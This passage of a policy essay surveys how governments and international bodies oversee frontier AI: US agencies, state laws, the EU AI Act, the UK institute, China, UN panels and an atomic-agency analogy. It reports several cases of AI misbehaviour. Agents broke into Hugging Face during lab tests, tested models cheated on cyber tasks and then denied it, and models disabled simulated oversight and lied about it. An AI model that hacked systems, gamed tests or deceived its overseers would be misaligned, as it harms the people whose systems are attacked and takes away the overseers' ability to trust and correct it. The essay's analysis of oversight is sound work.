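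Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but that neither companies nor other officials are legally required to listen to them. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export order, but its findings apparently had much less influence than a struggle among Trump's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

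The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A loan brings this year's total to about $15 million. In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. A bill that Congress has not passed would give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise up to $20 million a year.

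In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were more recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and influence. Others fear that political staff will soften findings that embarrass the industry. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders will have trouble telling who is right.

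### What six companies promised Trump

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
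- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

On paper, the accord covers more than the pre-release review, because it begins during training and includes alignment as well as hacking. But each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. If an auditor finds a serious problem, the company's board decides what to do.

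Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His administration has not explained how it will check that the companies keep their word. The signatories and their allies disagree about what the accord has achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

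A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that if a company broke its commitments, regulators or private parties might sue it for unfair or deceptive practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company had misled investors. The FTC, which is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, can demand documents and testimony, but it has no routine right to examine a model before release. It would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise as vague as having a team that ensures controls are "operating as intended".

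Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists as members FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes it as a coordinating body rather than a conventional regulator.

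The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), it will also examine how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how officials could better use their existing powers to respond. That could fill a gap, but Trump also told the force to keep America in the lead, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Ferguson therefore belongs to a group meant to help American AI companies stay ahead while his own agency investigates two of them.

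### What California and New York require

California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are confidential, but they give at least one government office a legal right to some information about unreleased models. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

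SB 53 would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For the compromise that OpenAI discovered on 5 July, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI could also have argued that it had nothing to report. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

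New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. If OpenAI had been subject to that rule and had treated the July compromise as an incident, its report would have been due on 8 July, a day after it restarted its tests and three days before agents got into Hugging Face. The Act also creates an office for frontier AI within the state's financial regulator and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, so the new office will receive reports but won't be able to block a release.

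The federal government has been trying to limit state laws of this kind. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules could override conflicting state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the administration needs a court or Congress to agree with it.

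The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July. Its sponsors' summary, reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), includes risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting, with requirements that vary by developer size. These provisions mostly require developers to disclose information and accept checks, rather than giving officials the power to halt training. The original text would also have stopped states from adding their own requirements on the same subjects. On 19 November, its co-sponsor Lori Trahan released an outline that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

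Companies have a reasonable case for a single national rule, since fifty different definitions of a dangerous model would be expensive to follow. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to a proposal to block state rules for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The bill's chances improved when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so they would still need Trump's consent or many Republican votes. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), compulsory rules on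 frontier models have support in both parties, but their scope and timing are uncertain.

### Europe's powers and the research exemption

The European Union has the strongest published powers over frontier models. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

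Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and evaluate models. It can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, who can ask for access to the model's source code. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the White House Accord nor Executive Order 14409 contains comparable powers.

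A Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and the reasons for accepting them. They also promise to report the most urgent incidents within days, two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, like the White House Accord, but Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it has done so. An American developer that stays out of the accord has no such duty.

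Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies before a model is on the market, because it exempts research, testing and development at that stage. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, concludes that internal research models and tests before release are generally outside its scope. If he is right, the Commission may have little power over incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which resulted from OpenAI's internal tests.

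The Act could also be read more broadly. It requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main pre-training run. The Act's preamble exempts a company's purely internal uses of its own model only if they are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that Anthropic's heavy use of an unreleased model to write code has become essential to its products.

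The broad reading is strongest for a model that a company later sells in Europe, and much weaker for one it never releases. The Commission's planned investigations of both companies may be its first serious test. Even if the Commission wins, it can only remove a model from the European market. That would be costly for an American developer but would not stop it from training another model in the United States.

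### Britain's testers depend on an invitation

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute probably knows more about frontier models than any other government body that publishes its work. In July 2026, it tested five of them for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Transformer compares the institute favourably with its American counterpart. The institute has more than three times the staff, and the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos describe several vulnerabilities it found but none found by the American centre. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, which gives its findings a route into government.

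But no law obliges a developer to let the institute test anything. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving the institute access, which had never happened with an Anthropic model. Later that month, the institute reportedly also got no early access to Claude Opus 5.5 or two OpenAI models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a report that the White House had asked both companies to wait until American officials had finished their own tests. A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies".

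The institute still has some access. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and it says that it remains in daily contact with industry. But the September releases show that this arrangement is fragile, because a decision made in Washington or San Francisco could end Britain's access to a model. A British law could require companies to submit models before selling them in the country, but it would be harder to apply to models that an American company uses only in the United States.

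### China checks chatbots before the public sees them

China already requires something like pre-release approval, though for a different purpose. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to complete a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can inspect a service, ask about its training data and algorithms, and suspend it if the company breaks the rules.

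These checks focus on what a chatbot tells people. A national standard lists risks such as content that undermines "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of privacy. Companies must ask the model a large sample of test questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. This test would reveal little about whether an AI agent might break out of a laboratory. The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, which leaves out most internal deployment.

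China's government is paying more attention to loss of control over AI. Official guidance issued in September 2025 discusses the danger but does not bind companies. On 3 November 2026, the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. Standards that covered the whole life cycle would have to include training and internal use. Companies have no new duties until the government produces a law.

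China's government can also do more than its written rules suggest. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing on the stock market two days before trading was due to begin. Officials could probably halt a training run at a Chinese developer without an AI law, but outsiders would have little chance of learning why they had or hadn't intervened.

### Too little checking or too much discretion

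Some critics of American policy say the government checks too little. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that leaving companies to police themselves weakens independent checks on systems that can do real harm. Secrecy about the government's review makes this worse, because researchers cannot point out mistakes in a test they have not seen. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for enforceable rules, said of the unpublished framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

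The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about unchecked power. It argues that the year's agreements define the companies' duties but leave the government's vague. Nobody has established which agency judges compliance or what counts as a breach. Yet officials can take a model off the market without publishing their reasons, and Emil Michael has said that they would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". A company may therefore accept a voluntary agreement because it fears these measures. Cato adds that much of what people do with AI is speech protected by the American constitution. A president could claim that a model was dangerous when his real objection was that it was "too woke".

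The government's treatment of Anthropic gives this worry some support. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The company was already fighting that earlier decision in court. This does not show that the jailbreak was harmless or that officials acted only out of spite. But without published criteria, Anthropic had no standard it could prove it had met, and the government could not show that it would have treated OpenAI the same way.

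A company in this position can sometimes go to court, contrary to Cato's conclusion. Anthropic's case against the Pentagon shows that companies can sue over some such decisions, and they can always raise constitutional objections. Export controls are harder to challenge because Congress has exempted them from most of the ordinary court review of government agencies. A company might also prefer to negotiate if it loses customers every week it is offline.

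A single law could address both complaints. It could give a regulator more power to inspect models but less freedom to act arbitrarily, by setting out what the regulator may demand, when it may order a halt and how a company can appeal. Anthropic took a similar position on the day of the shutdown, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" process grounded in technical facts. People would still disagree about how strict the law should be. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours limited government, already regards the voluntary review as licensing in disguise.

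A fair procedure takes time, which officials may not have if a model is breaking into other people's systems. American aviation law deals with this by letting the FAA suspend an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The airline then has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether there was an emergency, and the NTSB has five days to decide. Anthropic had no comparable appeal in June, and spent the nineteen days negotiating with the government that had issued the order.

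## What international bodies assess, and what they cannot require

Most governments have no frontier AI developer in their own country to regulate, and few have the technical expertise to assess a frontier model. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns in its preliminary report that many rich countries also lack this expertise. These governments rely on other people's accounts of the risks, including those that two international groups of scientists now write for them.

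Scientists working for international bodies collect existing research, judge how strong it is, and tell governments where experts agree and disagree. Their assessments can change a government's mind, but the scientists can't make a company open its records or a government act on what they find.

### The report that began at Bletchley Park

In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. With the support of 28 countries and the European Union, it commissioned a "state of the science" report on the risks of the most advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, agreed to lead the work. The first mandate lasted only a year, but the project continued. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second on 3 February 2026.

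More than 30 people write the *International AI Safety Report*. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The full draft then goes to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) and a panel of experts nominated by some 30 countries and international organisations. China nominated an expert for the 2026 edition, but the United States is not listed. The writers decide which comments to accept, so no government can veto a sentence. A nominee who objects can publish a dissent. In 2024, Ireland's nominee did so, calling the interim version's tone "excessively negative".

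*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) points out that the interim version drew only on published sources and had no way to include companies' private data. The 2026 version also synthesised published evidence. Companies could comment on the findings, but nobody could require them to supply information the writers had missed.

Published evidence also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition covers research from before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos could reliably complete some that take a person about three hours.

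The writers agree that loss of control would require an AI system with the ability to undermine human oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a position in the world that gave it the opportunity. They also agree that the systems of late 2025 fell well short. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers.

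Some experts think AI could plausibly cause human extinction. Others think it will never become capable enough, or that people monitoring it will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Much of this dispute is about systems that don't exist yet, so testing today's models more thoroughly would narrow it only a little.

The attack on Hugging Face, five months after the report was published, provided evidence on two of the three conditions, the tendency and the opportunity. It also made it less reasonable to expect monitors to notice in time. It was not loss of control as the report defines the term, because people could still stop the agents.

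The writers make no policy recommendations. For example, they explain that keeping AI out of critical infrastructure would mean losing some of its benefits, and that letting it in would increase the danger if safeguards failed, but they don't say which option is better.

### Forty scientists with no right to see records

The UN General Assembly created its own panel on 26 August 2025, without a vote. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and disclose their conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects, but it may not assess military AI.

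The United States had earlier supported the panel, but in February 2026 it voted against the appointment of the panel's members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against, according to the United Nations. China and Russia voted in favour. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate", Newsday reported. The panel still includes two Americans.

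The members first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said they included only findings with broad scientific consensus. The National quotes her summary: "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed." Requiring consensus makes the findings hard to dismiss as one faction's opinion, but it also tends to exclude the newest and most disputed evidence, including much of what insiders report about unreleased models.

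The panel says government experts mostly see the test results that companies choose to share, so confidence in a model's safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel also depends on developers, because its mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research, and the resolution gives it no power to demand documents, interview employees or test a model. Secretary-General António Guterres could not require experts from frontier laboratories to engage with the panel, but he encouraged them to do so when its brief on the Hugging Face attack came out in September, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

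A government that reads both reports should not count them as two independent opinions. Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel also cites that report as its source for the point about goodwill. The UN panel mainly adds breadth. Its members come from 37 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and the United States, and they cover jobs, languages and children's rights as well as loss of control.

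Pouget and colleagues warned in 2024 that no single body could be quick, technically deep and politically accepted at once. Governments are more likely to accept an assessment they help write, but their involvement slows it down and may weaken it. The paper recommended a slow UN report that governments would help write, alongside a faster one by independent scientists. But the UN chose independent scientists for its own report as well. They finished the first version in about three months, but no government has agreed to any of its text, so the US government can ignore it without breaking a commitment.

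The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is barred from prescribing policy, but it effectively makes recommendations. It writes that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and calls a UN-based forum for developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". It does not make the decisions that would cost somebody money, such as what level of risk should prevent a release.

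### What the climate panel changed

The usual model for such bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Its scientists write long reviews of the research, and representatives of 195 governments then approve a summary line by line.

| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN AI panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who settles the text** | The chair and writers | The 40 members | Scientists, then governments for the summary |
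| **Time between main reports** | About a year | A year | Five to seven years |
| **Evidence** | Published research | Existing research | Mainly peer-reviewed research |
| **Power to demand company records** | None | None | None |
| **Policy recommendations** | None | "Non-prescriptive" | None |

The IPCC gave negotiators a common starting point. Its first assessment appeared in 1990, and governments agreed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change two years later. Governments found it awkward to dispute the basic science at the next round of talks once their own officials had approved each line of a summary. They could argue instead about who should cut emissions, by how much, and who should pay.

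The common assessment did not settle those arguments. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024. They might have risen further without the IPCC, but nobody can measure that. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave both the UN climate convention and the IPCC, despite the country's decades of taking part in the IPCC's line-by-line approval.

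AI is harder to assess this way. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but the most informative evidence about frontier models is on the developers' own computers. A five-year cycle would be too slow, because a year-old finding about AI agents is already out of date. Climate negotiators could also measure temperatures and tonnes of carbon, and those who protected the ozone layer had something to measure too, but AI has no clear equivalent.

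Pouget and colleagues mention another drawback of involving governments, which is that critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. A summary of AI risks that the US and Chinese governments had to approve line by line would face the same pressure to compromise. If both governments signed it, it would also be more valuable than the present reports.

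### Institutes that test, and a meeting that talks

National AI safety institutes come closer to producing new evidence. Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The founders included Britain and the United States but not China. Members compare methods and have run joint tests to see whether different teams get the same results from the same model. But each institute must still obtain its own access to unreleased models, and the network could not restore the early access that Britain's institute lost in September 2026. The UN panel lists the network among several forums that are useful but "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

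The UN's forum for governments is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Under the General Assembly's resolution, it meets for at most two days a year, and its chairs write a summary of the discussion. Mila, Bengio's research institute, reports that the next meeting is in New York in May 2027. The chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will then contribute to a wider review of the UN's digital policy. That review may also determine whether the dialogue and the scientific panel continue.

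### What 22 leaders asked for

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a short declaration at the UN. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carried 22 names that day, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Among them were the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They made three requests:

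- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and help countries in every region to get scientific expertise.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

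The wording is cautious. States would only "explore" an institution, which would respond to a model crossing a threshold by calling a meeting. The signatories name no thresholds and do not mention slowing down. They also ask companies for "mandatory" tests, although only governments can make a test mandatory. The European Commission, whose president is a signatory, can already require some of these tests for models sold in Europe.

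Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The absence of Britain and France probably mattered less, since both governments were pursuing their own plans. Britain wants to develop safety standards through the G20 group of large economies, which it chairs in 2027. France called a UN Security Council meeting on AI for 23 September.

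According to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested at that meeting that states begin with narrow agreements everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to check one another's commitments, common tests for loss of control, and a system for reporting incidents that affect global security. The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose legal duties on every member state, but the United States and China can each veto any such duty.

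On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron won backing for a further text from governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the companies undertook to disclose known risks and provide ways of interrupting their models. Developers signed this text, unlike the September declaration. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties.

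Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks declarations like these waste time. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that governments are losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He says a world agreement would take years, whereas the European Union and the United States could enforce their existing laws now, including those against hacking. They could threaten executives with prison or companies with fines in the billions. He is right that governments have powers they have barely used. Using them would deter recklessness at OpenAI or Anthropic, but American and European courts could do little about a developer in China, and Chinese developers are the reason American companies usually give for not slowing down.

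### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). If a rogue agent from a company in one country broke into computers in the other, officials could use the channel to find out what was happening before they mistook it for an attack by the other government. That would be valuable, but it would help only after something had gone wrong, and the announcement doesn't oblige anyone to use the channel.

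Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

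The most specific promise therefore rests on one American official's word. The two governments made a firmer commitment in November 2024, after President Biden met Xi in Lima, when both published accounts saying that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Those accounts were not a treaty either, but each government had stated the commitment in its own words, which the other could cite.

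Spoken assurances could still help if the two governments are in a stag hunt, where both would prefer a joint pause to winning. But nothing they have published since September commits either government to slow AI development or to let the other check what its companies are doing.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Støre compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Governments founded the agency in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and check that nobody diverted it to weapons.

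At first, states accepted inspection mostly as a condition of particular deals, such as buying a reactor. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. Each country signs its own inspection agreement with the IAEA.

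A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it is kept. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, weigh and sample the material, and install seals and cameras. They check whether a "significant quantity" is missing, which is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For material that a state could quickly turn into a weapon, they aim to detect a loss within about a month.

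Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have both caught and missed cheating. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at one of the same locations. Governments responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to sign it. In 1992, inspectors found from samples that North Korea had produced plutonium on more occasions than it admitted. The IAEA cannot punish anyone, so its board reported the case to the UN Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

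Parts of the nuclear model would suit AI. Developers need specialised chips, and the UN panel notes that single companies hold at least 80% of the market at several steps in making them, so the crucial supplies come from a few places, as enriched uranium does. The nuclear bargain also offers something in return to countries that give up the option of nuclear weapons. The signatories of the September declaration hint at the same trade when they warn against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits.

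The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and does not require them to accept inspections. They admit inspectors only to civilian facilities they choose to offer. If an AI agency copied this arrangement, it could inspect Norway and Finland thoroughly, while the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, decided for themselves what to show. The agency would have to bind the leading powers first, which the nuclear system never managed to do.

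Inspectors would also struggle to define what they were counting. Eight kilograms of plutonium is dangerous whoever owns it. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used in training, which is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Inspectors also couldn't detect theft by checking for missing stock, as they can with plutonium, because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Any treaty to slow development would raise the question of whether inspectors could verify limits on AI by other means.

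A deeper mismatch is that nuclear inspectors confirm that material has stayed in peaceful use, while AI can cause harm even when its use is peaceful. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests, with no government trying to build a weapon. An inspector could correctly certify that a laboratory's work was entirely civilian without learning whether its models were under control.

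Accidents at civilian reactors are a closer parallel, and there the IAEA has much less power. Its safety standards are mostly advisory, and its experts review a plant's safety when the country invites them, much as METR works inside Anthropic. But nuclear accidents did lead to one binding rule that would transfer easily to AI: a country must notify others of a nuclear accident whose fallout could cross its borders. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 until Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later. That September, governments agreed a convention containing the rule, and it came into force the following month.

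## Whether AI development can outrun human decisions

Governments agreed on a rule for nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster, and reactors barely changed in that time. AI models change a great deal in five months, so some people doubt that anyone can still decide how AI develops. An older school of thought doubts that people decide how any technology develops.

### The idea that technology runs itself

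The French thinker Jacques Ellul gave the bleakest account in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He wrote about "technique", meaning every method that people adopt for its efficiency, from assembly lines to propaganda. He argued that once people can calculate which of two methods works better, they no longer really choose between them, because whoever picks the worse one falls behind. In his view, thousands of specialists each add a small improvement, and nobody directs the whole. This account is hard to test because a country that adopts a technology seems to confirm it, and if the country refuses, Ellul could reply that a more efficient method prevailed.

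The American political theorist Langdon Winner shared this worry but did not claim that technology has a will. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he examined what large technical systems need from society. An electricity company needs fuel, trained staff, steady demand and favourable laws, so its managers work to secure them, and people's goals gradually shift to suit the equipment they already have. Winner called this "reverse adaptation". A developer that has agreed to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power likewise has a reason to persuade customers and governments that they need more AI. But Winner thought people mostly enter such arrangements without much thought, so they could also decide against them.

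The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early on, but don't yet know what effects it will have. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. The European Union ran into this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, with its AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 barely dealt with general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and negotiators had to add rules for such models before they reached a deal in December 2023.

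To keep technology under control, Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can detect quickly and correct easily. A model that runs only on its developer's servers does fairly well by this standard because the developer can withdraw it within hours, whereas a model whose weights anyone can download does badly because the developer can't recall the copies.

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, argued that competition explains why technology seems to have its own momentum. A state can refuse a technology that confers military or economic power, but it then loses ground to states that adopt it. Over the long run, the states that refuse either adopt it too or lose their influence. Competing AI developers face a similar pressure. Unlike Ellul's account, Dafoe's predicts where restraint should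 fail, which is wherever a technology gives a large advantage and rivals are close behind.

### Technologies that people slowed or gave up

Many cases of restraint fit Dafoe's prediction. The US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, and the British-French Concorde made its last flight in 2003. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, and there is no confirmed case of it. A country loses little to its rivals by giving up either technology. Japan's rulers restricted gun-making in the seventeenth century, when the country's civil wars were over and no foreign power seriously threatened it, although historians disagree about how far guns disappeared. Japan rearmed soon after American warships arrived in 1853.

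Arms control between the superpowers fits less well with the idea that competition overrides human decisions. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. Under a 1987 treaty they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors check. They accepted these limits even though the weapons were valuable and each country was the other's main rival. The United States left the first treaty in 2002 and the second in 2019, so competition did eventually override both. But each treaty lasted about thirty years, and even three years would be a long delay in AI.

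These cases show that people can hold back a useful technology. They are weaker evidence about AI, because AI could give an advantage in almost every industry as well as in war. AI can also do engineering work on its own successors, which missiles and airliners could not.

### How AI could speed up its own development

Frontier developers use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If a better model does more of this work, the next model arrives sooner. The term "recursive self-improvement" usually refers to the extreme case, in which AI designs and builds its successor without human help, but progress can start to accelerate long before that.

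A simple equation gives the condition. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *g* the rate at which it grows:

*g* = *k* × *A*^(*a* − *b*)

Here *k* is a constant, *a* is how strongly better AI speeds up research, and *b* is how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If *a* is greater than *b*, the growth rate rises as AI improves. If *a* is less than *b*, the growth rate falls, even though AI is speeding up research. The table uses one value of *a* and three invented values of *b*.

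| *a* | *b* | Each doubling of *A* takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 16% less time than the one before |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | The same time as the one before |
| 0.55 | 0.80 | 19% more time than the one before |

In the first row, *A* would become infinite after a little more than six times the length of the first doubling. No real process can do that, so something the equation leaves out would have to limit the growth.

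Computing power is one candidate. The value of 0.55 comes from a growth model that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In it, the speed of software progress is proportional to

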